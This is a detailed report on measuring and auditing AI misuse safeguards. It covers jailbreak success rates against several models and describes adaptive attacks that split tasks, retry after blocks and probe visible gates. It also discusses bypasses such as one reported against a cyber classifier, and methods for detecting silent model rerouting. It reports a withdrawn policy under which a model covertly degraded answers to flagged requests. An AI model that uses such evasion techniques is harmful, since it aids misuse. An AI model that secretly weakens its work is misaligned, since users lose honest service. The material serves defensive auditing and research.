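An outsider with ordinary API access can test many more goals by using another model as the attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used this method with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, from harassment to cybersecurity. The study attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 in a later round.

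Fixed attacks, which make the same change to every request, almost never worked. Adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to choose the next attempt, did much better. The strongest succeeded on 8.5% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

The study calls both results "attack success rates" but counts attempts differently for each. It counts the adaptive attack once per goal, however many prompts it took, but counts each of the six versions of the fixed attacks as a separate attempt. Against Opus 4.8, the fixed attacks succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. If each success was on a different goal, they succeeded on 1.0% of goals. The adaptive attack's success rate was therefore about 50 times as high by the study's figures, but possibly only eight times as high if both are counted per goal.

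Most of the 7,826 goals, such as those about misinformation or harassment, are on subjects that Fable 5's classifiers don't cover. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic trained the model to refuse. The cybersecurity category is closer to a test of the classifiers. In that category, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 83 of about 730 goals against Opus 4.8 and on four against Fable 5.

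Empty replies complicate the comparison, because Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes from declining to answer. But Fable 5's classifiers block API requests by default, so they may have caused some of the empty replies. If so, the overall rate of 5.0% better measures the whole system, and 9.7% is the success rate for requests that get past the classifiers. The study doesn't settle this, since it didn't model production safeguards such as output filters.

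More automated effort brought diminishing returns. In the strongest attack on Fable 5, more than half of the successes came at the first of three steps. In Anthropic's public challenge, by contrast, all the complete successes came on the last two days, so a constant success rate is a poor assumption for either kind of attacker.

### Deciding what counts as a break

Testers have to decide whether each answer is harmful enough to count, and with hundreds of thousands of attempts they usually use another model to do this. Even a low error rate matters, as it does with reviewers of live traffic. If a grader wrongly accepted one in 1,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system, it would report about 198 false breaks alongside the one high-risk vulnerability.

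Anthropic found that the grader in the 2025 public challenge refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question, and that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. The grader also made the challenge easier than a real attack by giving participants immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

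Franco had one model flag apparent successes during the attack, then had five models from different companies judge them. A success counted if at least four of the five agreed. On its own, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of flagged answers, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. The table shows how the success rate changes with the number of judges required to agree, for the two attack methods that Franco ran in full on all three models.

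| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best at every threshold, so that result doesn't depend on setting the threshold at four judges. But Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 at the most lenient threshold and stronger at the other two. The panel reviews only the cases the first model flagged, so it can't find breaks that model missed. Franco did not have people check a large sample. In the small sample he read, about a fifth of the confirmed answers began like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A reviewer who read only the opening lines would have marked these as safe.

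A successful jailbreak also matters less if it makes the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search barely lowered GPT-5.6's score on CyberGym, a benchmark about finding software flaws. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Testers who report only whether a gate blocked an answer would treat these jailbreaks as equally serious.

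Claims of a break can be wrong in more basic ways. After Fable 5's launch, a researcher shared examples of what he said were jailbroken answers. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic said some didn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and an outsider would need the full answers and evidence of which model wrote them to check its conclusion.

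### Breaks that nobody reports

An absence of reports shows that nobody found a jailbreak only if everyone who finds one reports it. Some people may prefer to use a jailbreak, sell it or save it for a bounty with a bigger prize. If half of those who find a jailbreak don't report it, 1,000 hours without a report are consistent with up to six jailbreaks, or one every 167 hours.

A bounty's payment rules can make testers less likely to report what they find. Anthropic's 2025 challenge at first offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anyone who found a second universal jailbreak had little financial reason to report it, although Anthropic later chose to pay all four successful entries, $55,000 in total. Anthropic has since continued the private Fable 5 bounty with hourly pay, to keep people engaged in a very difficult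 task. Hourly pay compensates people for searching even if they find nothing, but it doesn't give them a stronger reason to report what they find. Organisers can reduce the problem by recording and grading every conversation, which lets them find successes that testers don't report.

Developers also choose what to publish. AISI's findings on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 all appear in the companies' own system cards. To the companies' credit, the cards include unflattering results, but readers can't tell whether they omit other rounds of testing. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That could be true even if less severe jailbreaks exist, or if someone found a critical one and didn't disclose it.

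### Checking a fix

After a red team breaks a safeguard, the developer usually changes it and runs the same attack again. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 initially succeeded on 10.0% of CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on, and on 0% after OpenAI added further protections. Anthropic similarly reported that its retrained cyber classifier blocked a known bypass in over 99% of cases. Such retests are necessary, but they cover only the attack the developer was trying to stop. In AISI's rounds with OpenAI, new universal jailbreaks followed each set of fixes.

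The tester also needs the version that the public will use. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times. OpenAI says AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns, but nobody outside the company had confirmed that the fix for AISI's jailbreak worked.

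An auditor can collect past jailbreaks and rerun them after every change to the gate, as software engineers do with a regression suite, a collection of tests for past faults. The suite will catch an old weakness that returns, but a developer who has trained on its contents should score close to 100%, regardless of how well the gate handles new attacks. The auditor can learn more by withholding some attacks from the developer. Suppose the developer receives half of a red team's jailbreaks and patches the gate. If the gate then blocks all of that half but only 60% of the other half, the developer has mostly taught it to recognise particular examples.

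Holding back all the work of some testers is better than holding back a random half of the attacks, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they compared classifiers on about 7,000 attack exchanges, all by red-teamers whose work had never been in the training data.

New releases need retesting even if the developer didn't intend to weaken anything. In Franco's study, attacks that reworded a request once, without using any feedback, succeeded on 0.42% of goals against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Over the same two releases, the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, and he did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with it. An auditor can avoid that problem by running a regression suite with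 a fixed attacker, though that attacker will slowly become weaker than the ones people use.

### From attack hours to an estimate of risk

A developer still has to decide whether a safeguard that resists evasion for, say, 50 hours is strong enough. In its February 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, AISI asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify their conclusion.

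In May 2025, AISI followed this with *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort evasion takes, then uses that estimate to model how much the effort would deter people who want to cause harm.

The following invented numbers illustrate such a calculation. Suppose 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a serious attack, and that this help raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Some give up if evading the safeguard takes too long.

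| Hours needed to evade the gate | People who persist | Extra successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.09 |

This approach is appealing because it uses red-team hours to estimate risk and lets others criticize the assumptions. The developer can also update the estimate after release. If bounty participants start finding jailbreaks in ten hours instead of 50, the estimated risk rises tenfold, and the developer can tighten the gate or restrict access.

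The calculation is weak because most of its inputs are guesses. Nobody has good data on how long people who want to build a weapon will spend on a jailbreak. It also treats everyone as equally capable, although the most persistent people are probably more dangerous than average. If the ten people who would each spend 50 hours gain ten times as much from the model's help, the figure in the last row rises from 0.09 to 0.9.

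Sharing causes a bigger problem, because the table assumes that each person has to find their own jailbreak. If someone publishes one and the developer takes a week to fix it, all 1,000 people can get help with no effort during that week. One such week a year would raise the total in the last row from 0.09 to about 0.26, so the speed of the fix can matter more than how many hours of attack the gate withstood.

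Finally, the calculation depends on how long a typical attacker would take, but red-teaming measures how long the testers took. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, experts took six hours, and a novice might need 60 hours or never succeed. A developer could estimate the difference by having novices and experts attack the same gate, but the published results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 include no such comparison.

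## How can an outsider tell which model answered?

Suppose an auditor asks Fable 5 a virology question that the gate should reroute, and gets a good answer. The gate may have missed the question and let Fable 5 answer it, or it may have caught the question and sent it to the fallback model, which also knew the answer. The auditor can't tell whether the gate worked without finding out which model answered.

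Developers often report which model answered, either in a notice to the user or in the data that comes with each answer. When they don't, or when an auditor doubts the report, the auditor can sometimes identify the model by statistically analyzing its answers alone.

### Notices, labels and refusal codes

In Anthropic's apps, the notice of a fallback comes with a label that names the model that answered. Which model takes over depends on the subject, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

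| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Building frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Programmers who use the API get more detail. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a blocked request returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The model's own refusals have the same stop reason, so if the category is missing, an auditor can't be sure that a classifier blocked the request.

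If the programmer has switched on automatic fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks the point where a different model took over. But once a request has fallen back, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model with no marker.

Suppose an auditor asks 20 questions in one conversation and the gate flags the third. Opus then answers the last 18, but only one of those answers has a marker. An auditor who relies on markers will attribute 17 of Opus's answers to Fable 5. One who relies on the model name may record 18 catches, although the gate flagged only one question. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists the models that worked on each answer. The record identifies the model correctly, but the auditor still has to ask each question in a new conversation to find out whether the gate would flag it.

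The classifiers also read everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text that the auditor didn't write can trigger a fallback. Testing with these features off is safest. If automatic fallback is also off, a block can't be mistaken for an answer. UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, can run tests this way and records each refusal's category when the API supplies one.

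### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI rerouted requests to a different model before it had a notice ready for most users. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, that classifiers would look for suspicious cyber activity and that this might affect security professionals, but it didn't mention that a different model might answer their requests.

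A week later, a subscriber noticed that Codex had slowed down and its answers felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2, an older model, had written a response, as he described in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 and adds that API request logs showed which model had responded. The notice was at first available only in a test version of Codex's command-line program, and the other versions were due to get it within days. The logs identified the model correctly, but a user had to suspect a switch before thinking to check them.

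OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to its forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. Those subscribers can no longer test that route.

When a request to one of the stronger versions of GPT-5.6 needs an additional safety check, OpenAI displays a message and may offer the user a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable version. If the user waits, the original model's answer either continues or is replaced by the words "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". That promise covers the retry option, but not necessarily every other way a request might be rerouted.

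### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard designed to give users no sign that it was active. The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them or the chips to run them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

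The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original passage on his blog the next day. Under the policy it described, Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. Anthropic might alter the prompt, fine-tune a small set of the model's weights, or use a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations to change its behaviour. A label naming the model would not have revealed any of these changes, because Fable 5 would still have been the model that answered.

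Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, described the policy as "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected instead that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to everyone else.

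On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that it also defended the restriction on national security grounds, because it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the system card to describe the new fallback. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

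Anthropic had a real reason for hiding the safeguard, and Willison reproduces its explanation in full. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by sending a request, seeing whether it triggers a fallback, and adjusting the next one. To withstand this, a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard gives attackers much less feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and release it sooner, with "very few false positives".

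But outsiders had no way to check that claim. If the classifier had flagged a researcher's harmless request, the researcher would have received a worse answer and probably blamed the model. Hiding the safeguard would therefore have made its false alarms as hard to notice as its misses. Anyone who tested Fable 5's ability to develop AI systems might also have reported the safeguard's effect as a limit of the model.

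The case against hiding the verdict seems stronger to an auditor, and Anthropic came to a similar conclusion, writing that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". It has since found another way to discourage probing. At launch, it didn't charge for requests that it blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for them if the classifier for biology, frontier development or extraction of the model's reasoning triggered the block. This makes attacks more expensive while keeping the verdict visible, although honest auditors also pay.

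### Detecting a weaker model from its mistakes

When a developer gives no signal, an auditor can look for a drop in ability. Take a set of harmless tasks, such as programming puzzles, of which the strong model solves 80% and the fallback model 50%. The auditor sends them to the service and counts the failures. The number of tasks needed is approximately:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

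Here *p*₀ is the success rate without rerouting and *p*₁ is the rate with it. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false accusation and an 80% chance of detecting real rerouting.

If the service reroutes everything, *p*₁ is 0.5 and the formula gives about 13 tasks. The approximation is rough for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives 14 tasks, with rerouting inferred if the model fails at least six. This test falsely accuses an honest service 4% of the time and detects complete rerouting 79% of the time.

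Partial rerouting is much harder to detect. If the service reroutes a random 10% of requests, the success rate falls only from 80% to 77% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%), and the auditor needs about 1,140 tasks. If it reroutes 1%, the auditor needs about 110,000.

The auditor also has to choose tasks that the strong model solves much more often than the fallback model does. If the fallback model solved 75% of them instead of 50%, the auditor would need about 420 tasks to detect even complete rerouting. These figures assume the auditor knows the strong model's success rate. If not, each model has to attempt about 31 tasks to detect complete rerouting in the original example, and about 2,300 to detect 10% rerouting.

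A test like this would suit the early Codex checks, which applied to whole accounts. OpenAI told affected users how to "regain access" to GPT-5.3-Codex, so even an ordinary programming task from an affected account might have reached the weaker model.

A visible notice lets an attacker see immediately whether a request triggered the gate. By the same calculation, an attacker or auditor facing a hidden safeguard might need about 14 answers to find out.

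### Comparing answers with a known model

Two models may solve the same tasks but use different words, and a statistical test can detect the difference. Comparing only the number of mistakes would miss it, because that discards most of the information in an answer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and compares the answers token by token. The test works out how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position:

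score = matches within the trusted sample + matches within the service's sample − 2 × matches between the samples

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches one from the service at only nine. The score is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if the same model had written all the answers. To see whether 6 could be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the score each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles score 6 or more, the two samples probably come from different distributions.

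With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test always detected a swap between models from different families. It detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, which is the more relevant result for a safeguard that falls back to an older model from the same developer. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released.

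A mismatch doesn't prove that another model answered. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes its answers. Differences in software can also change the answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest service might escape detection. The service could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the right model, so auditors need new questions. It could also mix answers from two models. When 20% of the answers came from a rounded copy of the model, the two-sample test did no better than chance. The test would probably do better at detecting a fallback to a weaker model, which usually differs more from the original than a rounded copy does. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because a hidden instruction may make it claim to be another model.

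Newer methods can detect smaller shares of substituted answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, because these make the whole batch more or less surprising. Finally, it counts the answers that still stand out. When another model wrote 10% of the answers to 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

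The method was worst at detecting the previous version of the same model. In one setting, it almost never detected that version, even with 400 requests. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, need only the text of the answers. They ask for random digits or short random strings, which language models produce with characteristic biases. Some strings are rare for the advertised model but common for a substitute. If *a* is the share of such strings from the advertised model, *q* the share from the substitute and *f* the share the auditor observes, then:

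share rerouted = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

For example, if the advertised model produces one of the telltale strings 2% of the time, the substitute 60% and the audited service 8%, the service is rerouting about 6 / 58, or 10%, of requests. An auditor could usually detect this with fewer than 100 requests, compared with about 1,140 of the programming puzzles. The advertised model rarely produces a telltale string, but it fails a fifth of the puzzles, which makes the few extra failures from rerouting harder to detect.

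In experiments on commercial models, Zhang and colleagues detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These figures cover only pairs of models that their method could tell apart well enough. The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies offering the same model, because their rounding and software differed.

Auditors can combine such tests with the data the service returns. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes checking reported token counts against the way a suspected model divides text into tokens, which can expose forged usage data. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by facts at the edge of their knowledge, and found that 7 of the 28 unofficial API endpoints it audited gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts whose outputs change visibly after even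 a tiny change to the model. An auditor could run such prompts regularly on a fallback model to detect when the developer updates it.

### Why harmless probes may never trigger the route

These tests mostly target resellers who swap in a cheaper model. Mei et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that such a service reroutes requests at random, so an auditor can test it with any prompt. A safety gate instead reroutes requests based on their content. It should not flag a programming puzzle or a request for random digits, so an auditor could send a million of them and never reach the fallback model. If a service passes 1,140 puzzles, that is good evidence that it isn't randomly rerouting 10% of requests, but it is no evidence about how it handles questions on virology.

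One solution is to use requests from the safety margin, which the gate often blocks. An auditor could ask virology questions with known answers and count the mistakes. But the auditor would also need to know how well Fable 5 answers those questions when the gate doesn't block them, and only Anthropic and the trusted partners with access to Mythos 5 can measure that.

It is easier to test whether the fallback model wrote the answers. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallback models for Fable 5, and anyone can send the same questions to those models directly. If the answers being tested differ clearly from both models' answers, probably neither model wrote them. The auditor can first check this method on visible fallbacks, which Anthropic labels with the model that answered.

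The auditor could also ask a safety-margin question and then request random digits in the same conversation. If the question triggered Anthropic's fallback, the digits should come from Opus, because the fallback usually lasts for the rest of the conversation. This test wouldn't reliably expose a safeguard like the one Anthropic withdrew, which could weaken the answer to a flagged request without changing the answer to the harmless request that followed. To detect that, the auditor would have to examine the answers to flagged requests, and no outsider had unweakened answers from Fable 5 to compare them with.

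## When does a missed request matter if weaker models can do the same?

In June 2026, a single reported bypass of Fable 5's cyber gate led to the model's withdrawal for 19 days. Anthropic accepted that the gate had missed something, but argued that weaker models could already do everything the bypass had unlocked. If so, the miss gave the user little or no capability gain over what other available tools offered.

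### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within three days, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly spoke to US officials, though about frontier models in general.

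On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

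Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested weaker models on the same work. It reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also trained the new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

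The government did not publish its reasons, and Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the official concern as the national security risk of a leading model that someone can manipulate into offensive work. There is a reasonable case for this view. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. A technique that produced routine results for Amazon might have produced more dangerous ones on a harder target. Anthropic's comparison covered the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it is much stronger evidence about those outputs than about what else the technique could make the model do.

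Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that almost all new releases would stop if the government recalled every model that had one.

Each party had a reason to favor its own account of the bypass. Anthropic wanted its best model back on sale. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply-chain risk. After such an unusual order, officials also had reason to want the bypass to look serious. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business and later helped Anthropic draft a scale for rating jailbreaks.

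Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the main evidence was never published, including Amazon's report, the government's evidence, CAISI's results and the data from Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic says other models "could" find the vulnerabilities, which might mean on the first attempt or once in 100 attempts with hints. It also doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified that figure, but Anthropic's post says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong.

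### What a miss adds to an attacker's chances

Suppose someone asks a guarded system to do a harmful task. Let *m* be the chance that the gate misses the request, *S* the strong model's success rate at the task, *F* the fallback model's success rate, and *A* the success rate of the best freely available alternative. Then:

guarded success = *m* × *S* + (1 − *m*) × *F*

capability gain = guarded success − *A*

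If *S* is 0.6, *F* and *A* are both 0.1, and *m* is 0.05, attempts using the guarded system succeed 0.03 + 0.095 = 0.125 of the time. The capability gain is 0.025. Of 1,000 people who each try once, about 125 succeed, compared with 100 who would with the alternative.

If neither the strong model nor the fallback is better than the alternative, the gain is zero even when the classifier misses every request it should catch. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon report.

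People whose requests are blocked can try again. If each try has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Using that figure for *m* raises the gain to about 0.32. Real tries aren't independent, because a gate that catches one wording will often catch the next. But an attacker who learns from each block may do better.

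Long tasks have the opposite effect. If a task takes three requests and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, all three pass only 0.0125% of the time. Even 20 tries at the whole sequence give only about a 0.25% chance of success. An auditor needs to measure *m* over whole tasks because a miss rate for single requests could make the risk look much too high or too low.

The alternative should also get the same number of attempts. Someone who can make 20 attempts with Fable 5 can make 20 with a free model too. If every attempt were independent, the free model in the example would succeed at least once 88% of the time and the guarded system 93% of the time, a gain of only 5 percentage points. The real difference could be larger, because a model that lacks the skill for a task will often fail however many times it tries. But comparing 20 attempts with the guarded system to one with the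 free model can exaggerate the gain several times over.

Rearranging the formula separates the gate's contribution from the fallback model's:

capability gain = (*F* − *A*) + *m* × (*S* − *F*)

The first part remains even if the gate never misses, because a strong fallback model can be better than anything else available. Anthropic avoids this problem in its comparison by counting Opus 4.8 as an available alternative. *F* then can't exceed *A*, but the result depends on accepting the company's previous release as part of the baseline.

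If the alternative is better than the fallback, the first part is negative, but a miss can still be harmful. A user who sees the fallback notice can switch to the alternative, so the actual gain is *m* × (*S* − *A*).

### Running the same tasks with and without the gate

An auditor can measure the gain end to end by running the same harmful tasks on the unguarded strong model, the guarded system and the fallback model. Running them on the best outside alternative supplies *A*. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) gives results for the first and third of these:

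| Task | Mythos 5, unguarded | Opus 4.8 | Added by a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 4.0 points |
| Progress towards an exploit on ExploitBench | 78% | 40% | 1.9 points |
| Finding a flaw and using it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 0.7 points |
| Reproducing a known flaw on CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0.3 points |

The last column is *m* × (*S* − *F*), calculated from Anthropic's scores. The same miss rate adds about 14 times as much to an attacker's chances of building a Firefox exploit as to their chances of reproducing a known flaw. A gate with a low average miss rate could therefore still help attackers a lot if its misses were concentrated on tasks like the one in the first row.

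Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards. They were off for ExploitBench, so it may do worse as a fallback model than these scores suggest.

Anthropic doesn't report scores for the guarded Fable 5. It argues that the classifiers fired so consistently in these tests that Fable 5 must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The safeguards flagged nearly every ExploitBench run, but only after 27 turns on average, and the stronger model did the work until then. If Opus 4.8 takes over a conversation that already contains that work, it may get further than it would have alone. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that a single model does the whole task. An auditor would have to run the guarded system to find out whether Opus 4.8 does get further.

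Detecting misses by comparing the guarded system with its fallback model takes more runs than most benchmarks provide. With a 5% miss rate, the guarded system should build a Firefox exploit about 12.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the fallback model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the auditor needs about 750 runs of each system. Anthropic's Firefox test had 250 runs per model.

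These benchmarks also don't include attempts to evade the gate. Anthropic tested that separately with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The attacker could split a task into smaller parts and start again after being blocked. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks using Opus 4.7, 57% using Opus 4.8 and 5% using Fable 5, each with its normal safeguards. On tasks like these, an attacker would do much better using Opus 4.8 than trying to get past Fable 5's gate.

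But Anthropic chose these tasks, like those in its bug bounty, because older Opus models could usually complete them. An attacker who succeeds has done something a weaker model could also do, so the tasks are a poor measure of capability gain. Measuring that gain requires tasks that only the strong model does well.

One result came closer to this. An external tester spent five days adapting an earlier approach to the launch version, then got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. If the same approach had worked on Fable 5, the tester would have had a model that builds such exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

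In October, Anthropic published a more direct comparison for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how the model did on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber operations with several stages, at three settings of the gate. Each setting had 50 runs:

| Who the setting is for | Runs blocked | Runs that succeeded |
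|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50 | 0 |
| Verified defenders | 46 | 4 |
| Verified red teams | 0 | 34 |

In the last row, *S* is 68%. In the first row, the gate blocked every run at the first prompt, so the stronger model had no chance to do useful work before the flag. By the rule of three, up to 6% of such runs could still get past the gate. Help Net Security gives no score for the fallback model on the same challenges, so we can't tell from these results how far a blocked user could have got with it.

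### Which cyber requests the gate should stop

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers use. Anthropic separates them mainly by whether a use helps attackers more than defenders:

| Category | Reason for the category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
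| High-risk dual use | Normal work with permission, an attack without it | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Tends to help defence | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
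| Benign use | Little or no potential for abuse | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Requests to look for vulnerabilities fall into two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same flaws. A classifier has to choose between them before anyone knows what is in the code, and a request such as "check this program for security flaws" is worded the same in both cases.

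The Amazon finding shows that the categories and the capability-gain test can give different results. Anthropic described the bypass as a borderline case within the safety margin that involved only routine defensive work. But one of the outputs was code demonstrating an exploit, and the July document says that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The categories make that output look like a miss on a high-risk request, but it provided no capability gain because even Haiku 4.5 could produce it.

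### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The prompts that get through may still be hard to find. But if some misses are unavoidable, developers need to decide which to fix first.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published alongside the four categories, is meant to help with this. It gives a jailbreak a score on each of four axes:

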